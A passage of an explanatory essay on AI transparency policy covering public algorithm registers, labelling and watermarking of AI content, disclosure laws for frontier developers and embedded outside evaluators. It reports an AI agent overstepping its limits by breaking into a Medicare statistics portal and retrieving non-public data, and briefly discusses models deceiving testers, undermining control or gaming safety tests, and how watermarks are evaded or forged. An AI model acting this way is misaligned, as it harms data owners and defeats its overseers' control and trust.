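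Few bodies used the standard while it was voluntary. In February 2024, the government announced that central departments would have to use it. In May 2025, the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, which leaves only six from the standard's first two years or so. The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to the OECD article. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, which is undated but may be later, found 136 records from 73 public bodies, or fewer than two each on average.

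These numbers do not show what share of the government's tools the register covers. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025, departments had published records for every tool they had identified by that March as falling within the rules. This leaves out tools that nobody had identified, tools that came later, and the many agencies and other public bodies attached to departments. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to take part, although councils and police forces make many of the decisions that affect people most directly.

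No one independently checks the records either. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), a senior official in each organisation is responsible for keeping them accurate and complete. An organisation that fails to register a tool can still use it and faces no formal consequences. The rules also allow exemptions, so a citizen who finds no record cannot tell whether a department has no such tool, has an exemption or has failed to report it. Still, the jump from six records to 59 suggests that an instruction from central government can have a large effect even without penalties.

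There is much less evidence that anyone uses the records to hold officials to account. The Government Digital Service says it analysed published records in March 2026 to assess how well they increased public understanding and trust, but its summary gives no results. Analysing the records can show whether they are clear, but not whether a claimant or a reporter has read them. Aula and Erkkilä cite an experiment in which explaining an algorithm's decisions increased citizens' trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, which suggests a register alone may do little for trust.

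Trust is also a poor measure of accountability, because an honest record of a badly designed system should make people trust it less, and a vague record might reassure them. Evaluators would do better to look for court cases, news investigations and parliamentary questions that began with a record, and then check whether the public body changed anything as a result.

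## What happens when people are told that AI was used?

A public register helps people who look up a system, but most people encounter AI without looking for it, such as when a voice on the phone offers them insurance or a video of a candidate appears in their social media feed. Two separate duties apply to these encounters: telling people that they are talking to a machine, and marking content that a machine made.

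A company can fulfil the first duty with one sentence at the start of a call. The second is harder because the mark has to stay with the file when it is shared. A fake video of a politician reaches people who never dealt with the system that made it, and the people who pass it on often have a reason to remove the mark.

### What a label is for

Some labels exist to prevent deception. A widower who confides in an online companion has reason to want to know that he isn't talking to a person, however good the advice is. The label can be very short, but he has to see and understand it before he confides anything.

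The label "made with AI" is a poor guide to whether content is reliable. An AI-drawn diagram of the heart may be accurate, while a real photograph of a flood misleads people if someone posts it as a picture of a different town. Labels such as "this event did not happen" or "no doctor has checked this advice" would help people more.

People who trace where content came from, such as fraud investigators, want details that most other people don't care about. If a hundred accounts post fake videos, records showing that one system made them all within an hour could expose a coordinated campaign. These details can stay hidden in the file if investigators have a tool that reads them.

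The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out three purposes for the EU's disclosure rules. The rules should reduce deception and fraud, help people decide how far to trust what they see, and let them verify its origin, but no single label does all three well.

### How marks work and how they fail

A visible label is a caption, an icon or a spoken notice. It needs no special software, but anyone can crop it out or add a false one, such as "AI-generated" on a genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe.

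Signed provenance data is a record attached to a file. When a program makes an image, it records which system made the image and when, and calculates a short fingerprint of the image. It then signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key. A viewer's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with a matching public key. If someone has altered the image since, the fingerprints differ and the check fails. Content Credentials, an industry standard, works this way.

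These records are hard to forge without the key but easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file with no record, and websites often strip the data from uploads. A valid signature proves only who signed the record. Someone could use a camera that signs its pictures to photograph a screen showing an AI image, and the photograph would have a valid signature.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe one for text. Before the model picks each word, the program uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and nudges the model towards green. Readers notice nothing, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green words and calculate

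z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words, g is the number of green ones and γ is the share that would be green by chance. If γ is one half, a 200-word text would have about 100 green words by chance. If it has 140, z is about 5.7, and an unmarked text would score that high less than once in ten million times.

If someone rewrites half of the text in their own words, the untouched half still has about 70 green words and the new half has about 50. The total of 120 lowers z to 2.8. Roughly three in every thousand unmarked texts would score at least that high, so a university that accused students on this evidence would accuse some innocent ones. Very short texts can't be tested reliably, since ten unmarked words will all be green by chance about once in a thousand times. Anyone who works out the rule can also forge the watermark by writing with green words.

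Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, providers should generally combine several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). This makes content less likely to lose every mark. But content may come from a system that never added any, so failing to detect a mark does not show that a person made the content.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides the work between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them.

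| Situation | Who must act | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interact directly with an AI system | Provider | Design it to tell them so by the start of the interaction | It is obvious that they are dealing with AI |
| A system generates or manipulates text, images, audio or video | Provider | Add a machine-readable mark and make a means of detection available | Standard editing and minor changes |
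| A system infers emotions or sorts people by biometric data, such as their faces | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | Some law enforcement uses |
| A deployer makes a deepfake | Deployer | Label it so that people can see or hear the label | A lighter label for evident art, fiction or satire |
| A deployer publishes AI text to inform people on matters of public interest | Deployer | Label it | A person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

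The other four duties also have exceptions for law enforcement, but members of the public who report a crime through a police chatbot must still be told that it is AI.

The European Commission reads "obvious" narrowly, to mean that an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt". A coding tool sold only to professional developers would qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot would not. The chatbot's provider cannot rely on the terms and conditions, a vague word like "assistant", or a notice that "services on this website use AI" to inform users. Aer Lingus's bot, which disclosed that it was a bot only when asked, would now break the rule if it used AI rather than just fixed replies. One clear notice is usually enough, but AI companions and systems that give health or financial advice are likely to need reminders. An AI agent that books a table or negotiates a contract should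 also disclose whom it is acting for.

The duty covers only direct interaction with AI. If an employee uses AI to draft a reply, checks it and sends it, the customer does not have to be told that AI was used.

The law requires a deployer who publishes a deepfake to label it visibly, even if the provider has already added a machine-readable mark, because viewers should not need a tool to learn that a video is fake. Deepfakes also include realistic depictions of people and events that never existed, and advertisements that make a product look better than it is. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because nobody would take it for real.

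The exception for text makes most sense if the purpose is reliability. A newspaper can publish an article that AI wrote, without a label, if an editor has reviewed it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. A superficial grammar check does not count as review. Readers can hold the publisher responsible for mistakes in the article, but they do not learn that AI wrote it.

A larger gap is that someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons and posts it on social media has no duty to label it, and Article 50 doesn't require the platform to label it either. The AI system's provider must still mark the file, but the Commission can only encourage platforms to preserve the mark and show it to users.

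Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. The other duties had no grace period, but nobody has to label deepfakes made before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The guidelines are not binding, so courts may interpret the duties differently.

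### California's hidden disclosure

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August 2026. SB 1000, which rewrote the act and applied as soon as it became law on 30 September, dropped the only rule about visible labels. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), companies no longer have to offer users the option of adding a visible disclosure to their images, video and audio.

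Companies must still embed a hidden disclosure where technically feasible. According to the text of the law published by CalMatters (2026), the disclosure must include a unique identifier and state the company, the system and its version, the time and date, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Companies must also provide a free tool that checks for these disclosures. The law previously covered only generative systems with more than a million monthly users, but it now covers any that the public can use in California. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The disclosure rule does not cover text.

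The legislature says it was cautious about visible labels because people lose trust when a visible label contradicts the hidden data. That can happen, but the resulting law mainly serves people who trace where content came from. Senator Josh Becker's office acknowledges in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* that online content "will look much the same". A voter who sees a fake video has to suspect it first, then take it to the right company's tool.

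This should become easier in 2027. From 1 January, large platforms must give users an easy way to see the provenance data of uploaded content, as DLA Piper (2025) reports. A year later, makers of phones, cameras and voice recorders must let people add such data to what they record, which helps photographers prove that their pictures are real.

### What disclosure costs the person who makes it

Companies have long had a commercial reason to keep quiet about using AI. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. An undisclosed chatbot sold as much as skilled staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable, although it was the same bot. AI has become far more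 familiar since then, so the drop might be smaller today.

People also trust someone less when that person discloses using AI in their own work. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged someone who either disclosed using AI for a task or did not. Students' trust in a professor was 16% lower when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm that disclosed AI use in its advertising was 18% lower, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who disclosed AI use was 20% lower. Changing the wording of the disclosure did not remove the loss. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

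Two further results matter for the law. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so telling people that disclosure is required doesn't prevent the loss. Trust also fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the person admitted it. People who use AI therefore keep more trust by admitting it than by being exposed, but they keep the most if they stay silent and nobody finds out. Suppose admitting AI use lowers trust in a designer by 16 points and exposure would lower it by 25. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 64%, and for most work it is probably far below that.

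These experiments measured what people said about mostly hypothetical professors and designers. A client who has worked with a designer for ten years may well react differently.

### Do labels change what people believe?

AI labels affect what people think of a message much less than what they think of the person who sent it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people's opinions moved,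 how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a wrongdoing. Many of those who received a warning, and believed it, were still influenced by the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

Labels do affect how people judge news headlines. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made it seem less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third the size of labelling a headline "false". Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article with no human involved. The results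 may differ from those of the policy study because readers can weigh an argument for themselves but have little except the source to go on when judging a headline.

AI labels therefore don't help readers tell true claims from false ones, because they either have no effect on belief or lower it for true and false claims alike.

### Does unlabelled content seem more genuine?

When some images are labeled as AI-generated, people may assume that the rest are real. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, with more than 1,300 participants in the US and EU. Labeling AI images made false claims shown with them less credible, as intended, but it did the same to true claims. It also made false claims more credible when they were shown with human-made images, which had no label.

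A missing label is some evidence that AI wasn't used, but its strength depends on how many people label their AI content. Suppose 400 of 1,000 campaign videos were made with AI and campaigns labelled 30% of those, or 120 videos. Of the 880 unlabelled videos, 280 would still involve AI. That is 32%, compared with 40% of all the videos, so a missing label should barely reassure anyone. If campaigns labelled 95%, only 20 of the 620 unlabelled videos, or about 3%, would involve AI, and viewers could reasonably rely on a missing label. Partial labelling is dangerous because people may already treat a missing label as good evidence when it is still very weak.

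### Who labels in practice

Actual compliance looks closer to the first case. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU rules applied and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. Marks can also be lost before they reach the viewer. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

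Political campaigns have a motive to leave labels off. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026). The true share could be higher, because disclosed AI videos are easier for researchers to find. The campaigns did not necessarily break the law, since American rules differ from state to state. Nor were all the videos deceptive, since AI footage of a sunrise over a wheat field, unlike an invented speech by an opponent, does not mislead anyone about a candidate.

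It is too early to judge compliance with the new laws. The EU's last grace period for marking ended only on 2 December, and California's duties for platforms have not begun.

### Why require disclosure at all?

The experiments suggest that people who honestly disclose using AI are trusted less for it, although officials often defend disclosure as a way to build trust. Labels also seem to do little to protect people from persuasion or help them tell true claims from false ones. If these three aims were the only reasons to require disclosure, the evidence would count heavily against it.

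The better reason for disclosure is that people are entitled not to be misled about whom they are dealing with or what they are looking at. The customer who hung up on the sales bot may have missed a good product, but whether to buy from a machine was up to her. The company increased its sales by taking that choice away. People are entitled to this honesty whether or not disclosure improves their decisions, so the persuasion studies don't undermine this reason.

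Students who submit an essay normally assume that their teacher will read it. If the professor stays silent about grading with AI, he knowingly takes advantage of that assumption. A critic could object that the loss of trust is mere prejudice, so disclosure would penalize him unfairly if his AI grades as accurately as he does. Nobody would make him disclose his religion just because some students would trust him less. The critic is right that an audience's curiosity doesn't justify a duty to disclose, but silence about his religion doesn't take advantage of a similar assumption. People also don't assume that spellcheckers weren't used, so a duty to disclose them would reduce trust in people without correcting any false belief.

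This reasoning supports the EU's exceptions for obvious chatbots and minor editing. It fits less well with the exception for reviewed text, because most newspaper readers probably assume that a person wrote the article, and an editor's approval does not make that true. California's law satisfies the claim only for people who think to check.

If disclosure is voluntary, the trust penalty makes honest designers lose clients to those who stay silent, so a rule that binds everyone is fairer. But if nobody enforces the rule, only conscientious designers will obey it, and they will still lose clients. Hidden marks can help with enforcement, since an inspector could use them to find deepfakes that a company published without a visible label.

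A label also shows only where content came from. People who believed the warning about the fake confession still thought worse of the person in it, so that person still has grounds for complaint. The European Commission treats labelling and legality as separate matters, and a correctly labelled deepfake can still be illegal.

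## What should developers of the most capable models disclose, and to whom?

A label on an AI-generated video or a good letter explaining a loan refusal reveals little about the general-purpose model that may be behind it. One large language model can draft refusal letters, write software for a hospital and help a student with chemistry, so its developer cannot foresee most of the decisions it will affect. Some of the gravest risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or breaking into a computer system without being asked, involve no decision about a person. To judge such risks, people need to know how the developer built the model, what happened in testing, and what the developer plans to do if something goes wrong.

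Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so these questions arise before the public has access. Many of these models run as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, therefore studies companies as well as their products. The developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

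### What there is to disclose

A developer could release six main kinds of information:

- Training data: where the company got the text, images and other material, and whether it had permission to use them.
- Capabilities: what the model can do, including dangerous things such as finding security flaws.
- Test results: which tests the company ran, with which safeguards switched on, and how the model did.
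- Safety plans: which results would make the company delay a release, and who would decide.
- Incidents: what has gone wrong, who was affected and what the company did about it.
- Internal use: how far the company relies on AI for its own research, what its agents can reach, and who watches them.

Different people need different information. A novelist who suspects that a company copied her books needs a list of data sources, not test scores. A hospital that builds software on the model needs to know where the model fails. A government that plans for emergencies needs to know about incidents and how companies use their models internally, which is the information companies are least likely to publicize.

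### The case for disclosure

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics how the state should govern generative AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* with an approach they call "trust but verify", in which developers would publish information about their systems to a clear standard and outsiders would have ways to check it. The report finds "systemic opacity in key areas", including how companies acquire data, keep models safe and secure, and test them before release, and what effects the models have afterwards.

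Part of the argument for disclosure is that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, unlike medicine, which can rely on randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour policies that generate evidence. If ten developers have to publish how they test whether their models could help someone build biological weapons, a legislature can compare the methods before making any compulsory.

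Companies choose what to include in the documents they publish, so the report adds three other ways to get information. Whistleblower protection covers employees who reveal, for example, that the company skipped a test. A safe harbour protects outside researchers, who might otherwise fear a lawsuit or a blocked account for probing a model without permission. A system for reporting harmful events would record what goes wrong after release, since even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm.

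The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of how much developers publish about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. It lists 100 items, on subjects such as data, computing power, risks and use, and gives a company one point for each item it discloses. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. It then fell to about 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects.

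The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks. The 2025 edition introduced harder questions and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index itself also partly caused the earlier rise, because developers gave the researchers information they had not published before.

A score of this kind counts a developer's answers, whether or not they are true or important. Suppose one developer publishes its energy use, its licence terms and the wages of its data workers, and another discloses three serious incidents. Both gain three points, but only the second has told the public about a danger. The score also doesn't measure safety. IBM has the highest score in the index, at 95, but a company that scores 40 might test its models far more thoroughly. The index also cannot give credit for what a developer shows a regulator or an evaluator in confidence,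 although for some questions that matters more than anything the developer could publish.

### Reasons to withhold

Security is the most serious reason for confidentiality. A complete account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards would help others do the same. The company can still publish that testers succeeded, how long they needed and whether it has fixed the weakness, while sharing the method only with people who have to check the fix. Even this limited sharing carries some risk, because anyone who holds a secret can lose it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and searched its public systems for weaknesses in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an obvious target.

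Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Details of a training method might save a rival months of work, so a company that had to publish them would have less reason to invest in the research. As with the lender's points table, this justifies keeping the details from the public but not from inspectors. Companies also sometimes overstate how much this concern justifies withholding, since a competitor would learn very little from, for example, a report that an agent broke into someone's server.

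Privacy limits disclosure too. Training data can contain personal information, and users' messages to a chatbot, which are the most revealing evidence of how they use it, may include details about their illnesses or marriages. Counts and categories are usually enough for the public, but an investigator who wants to know whether a chatbot encouraged a particular user to harm himself needs the conversation itself.

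In the United States, companies can challenge a disclosure law for compelling them to speak. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because the reports would probably have forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. AI disclosure laws are easier to defend when they require facts, such as which tests a company ran and when a breach occurred. An order to publish the company's view of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is more open to that challenge.

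The last reason is that reporting is harder for small companies. A company with thousands of staff can write a safety report for every model, but a start-up of 12 people might spend a month on one. Bommasani and colleagues call legal thresholds, based for example on computing power or the number of users, "often imperfect but necessary". They also want states to harmonise their rules so that developers do not have to prepare several versions of the same document.

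Disclosure can also take the place of change. Suppose a company's safety plan promises to "consider" delaying any model that fails a test. Without hiding anything, the company could publish the plan, report every failure, say it had considered a delay, and release every model on time. The California report presents its principles as a package partly for this sort of reason. It calls on authorities to act on the harms that incident reports reveal and to look for gaps in their powers. Where no authority can act, a safety report is mainly useful to journalists and to customers who can switch to another provider.

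### What the laws require

California enacted SB 53 three months after the report appeared. Its full requirements apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

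| Law | What the public gets | What authorities get | Deadlines | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request; for the most capable models, serious incidents and, under the code, a safety plan and a report on each model | Model report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
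| California, SB 53 | A safety plan, and a report with each new model | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from internal use | Report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries normally every three months | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety plan | Critical safety incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

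The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) also gives New York's revenue threshold, deadline and first fine. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require an annual independent audit of large developers, beginning in 2028. This is a substantial difference from the other two states, which mostly rely on companies to describe their own conduct.

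In the EU, most of the safety documents go to the Commission's AI Office, and the code asks developers to publish summaries of them only where that would help to assess or reduce serious risks. Companies that build on a model also receive an account of its capabilities and limits. In California, anyone can read a large developer's safety plan and see how far outside evaluators took part in testing, so a safety researcher would learn more from the Californian report. SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU duty on training data, however, so a novelist would learn more from the European summary.

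The code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the act and show how they do so.

SB 53 lets developers black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can recover it later. But a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that the main duties cover, whereas the European maximum is at least €15 million.

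### A breach that Australia learned of in September

The value of a disclosure can depend on when it is made and who receives it, as in the case of an OpenAI agent and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get private data from a health institute, then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later reported finding no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

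OpenAI had noted the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an address for tips from the public that staff checked once a day, and they saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

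Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). According to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The same article cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the incident when he met the acting prime minister earlier that month.

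About 54 days passed before OpenAI noted the breach, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery affects only the second delay. A 15-day rule would have required the email by 27 August, and a 72-hour rule by 15 August. To shorten the first delay, OpenAI would have needed to watch its agents more closely, which a reporting deadline alone doesn't ensure.

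Even so, SB 53 would probably not have applied. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that cause death or injury or result from a catastrophic risk materialising. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that copies files from a statistics portal does not clearly fit. If the law had applied, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, while the people who could close the hole in the portal were in Canberra.

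The agency did not need a complete account to take a portal offline, though OpenAI's wish to provide one is understandable, since early reports are often wrong. A three-line warning to a named security officer in August, followed by the full report in September, would have let the agency act sooner and still given OpenAI time to complete its account. It made sense to tell the agency first and the public soon afterwards, because other attackers could have used the flaw if OpenAI had announced it before Services Australia fixed it. The messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, which is a weaker reason for keeping it quiet.

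### Evaluators inside the company

A written disclosure is not enough to answer some questions. If a developer reports that its agents rarely misbehave, a reader would want to know who checked and what they examined. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the companies and publish some of their findings.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of its information would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and relies on them to share evidence and conclusions with everyone else. Evaluators should have relevant expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money.

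Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic") (2026). But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

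OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether its safeguards would notice.
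- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and is expected to test the company's monitoring again.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since helping a company repair its models is useful but does not provide a check on the company.

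How much the public will learn depends on the terms of the assessment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually specific about them. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, sees the report in advance and can ask for the removal of non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, controls the rest of the text, and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

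The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most. These models may have fewer safeguards than public ones, as the agent that entered the Medicare portal did. If Transluce discovers that an internal model deceives its testers, the board committee will know, but the ban will keep the finding from the public.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Requiring confirmation protects readers from rumours but gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can bring to light. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation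 with an employee who approaches it without prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm answer. Readers know this only because the agreement lets Apollo explain the conditions of its work. Without that right, they could mistake an inconclusive report for a reassuring one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot.

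Developers can also affect when findings appear. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Computer security researchers commonly give companies such a period, for the same reason that Services Australia needed to hear of its flaw before the public did. That reason no longer applies once the company has fixed the problem, and a delay with no end date would let the company block publication.

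### A verdict without the evidence

Two METR reports from November show what inside access can add. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

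At that rate, research that used to take 197 days would take 100, and at a factor of exactly two it would take 98.5. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower factor. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have reached that judgement from the public report.

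They cannot check it now either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list much of what was missing. Readers still have to take the redacted evidence on trust, though knowing how much they are taking on trust is better than not knowing.

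Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned against relying on this kind of arrangement. A bank examiner can compare a bank's accounts with settled rules, but nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests. The term "auditing" therefore implies a standard that does not exist, and researchers have to see the evidence and argue about it to develop one. METR's own report supports Cotra, since it describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations. When the experts who saw the evidence are unsure what it means, it would be useful to have a second group examine it.

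That does not oblige Anthropic to publish its training methods. It could show the same evidence to a second team under the same confidentiality, and publish where the two teams disagree. Someone who has read the full text can also judge the redactions. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) examined how much the company had removed and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. Commercial secrets age quickly in this industry, and a passage withheld to preserve Anthropic's lead can be released once competitors have caught up. Each such redaction could therefore carry a date on which the company must release the passage or defend the redaction again.

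## How should a law or standard specify transparency?

People who recognise that transparency matters still have to decide what to disclose, to whom and under what conditions, as Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) point out in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*. Those drafting a law have to make these decisions in advance, for companies that may not want to comply and judges who may have to decide whether they did.

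### Five uses of transparency in policy

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) compares five attempts to write transparency into policy, ranging from a precise rule about individual explanations to a general order to disclose files.

| Policy | What it asks of the technology | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Specific, accurate reasons for each refusal of credit | The applicant |
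| US Federal Reserve guidance SR 11-7 (2011) | Tests and records good enough for independent staff to challenge a bank's model | The bank's own reviewers and its supervisors |
| Colorado SB21-169 (2021) | An account of how insurers use outside data and predictive models, and results that do not discriminate unfairly | The state insurance regulator |
| Proposed EU AI Liability Directive (2022) | Logs and documents that a court can order a company to hand over | People who sue, and the court |
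| Idaho H118 (2019) | Everything that went into a tool for assessing defendants before trial | Anyone, but mainly defence lawyers, researchers and watchdogs |

The American credit rule, which requires lenders to send adverse action notices, is the most exact of the five. The reasons in a notice must be factors the lender actually considered, so lenders have an incentive to use models they can explain. In a source O'Shaughnessy cites, an officer at one lender says the rule makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what they rely on.

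But even this rule left open how faithful an explanation has to be, an important question for machine learning. Under the first Trump administration, the regulator praised the rule's "built-in flexibility" towards AI. In 2022, under new leadership, it warned that a model's complexity was no excuse for failing to explain a decision, and that explanations based on an approximation of the model might not be accurate enough. Although the wording of the rule had not changed, the warning cast doubt on whether many post-hoc explanations complied.

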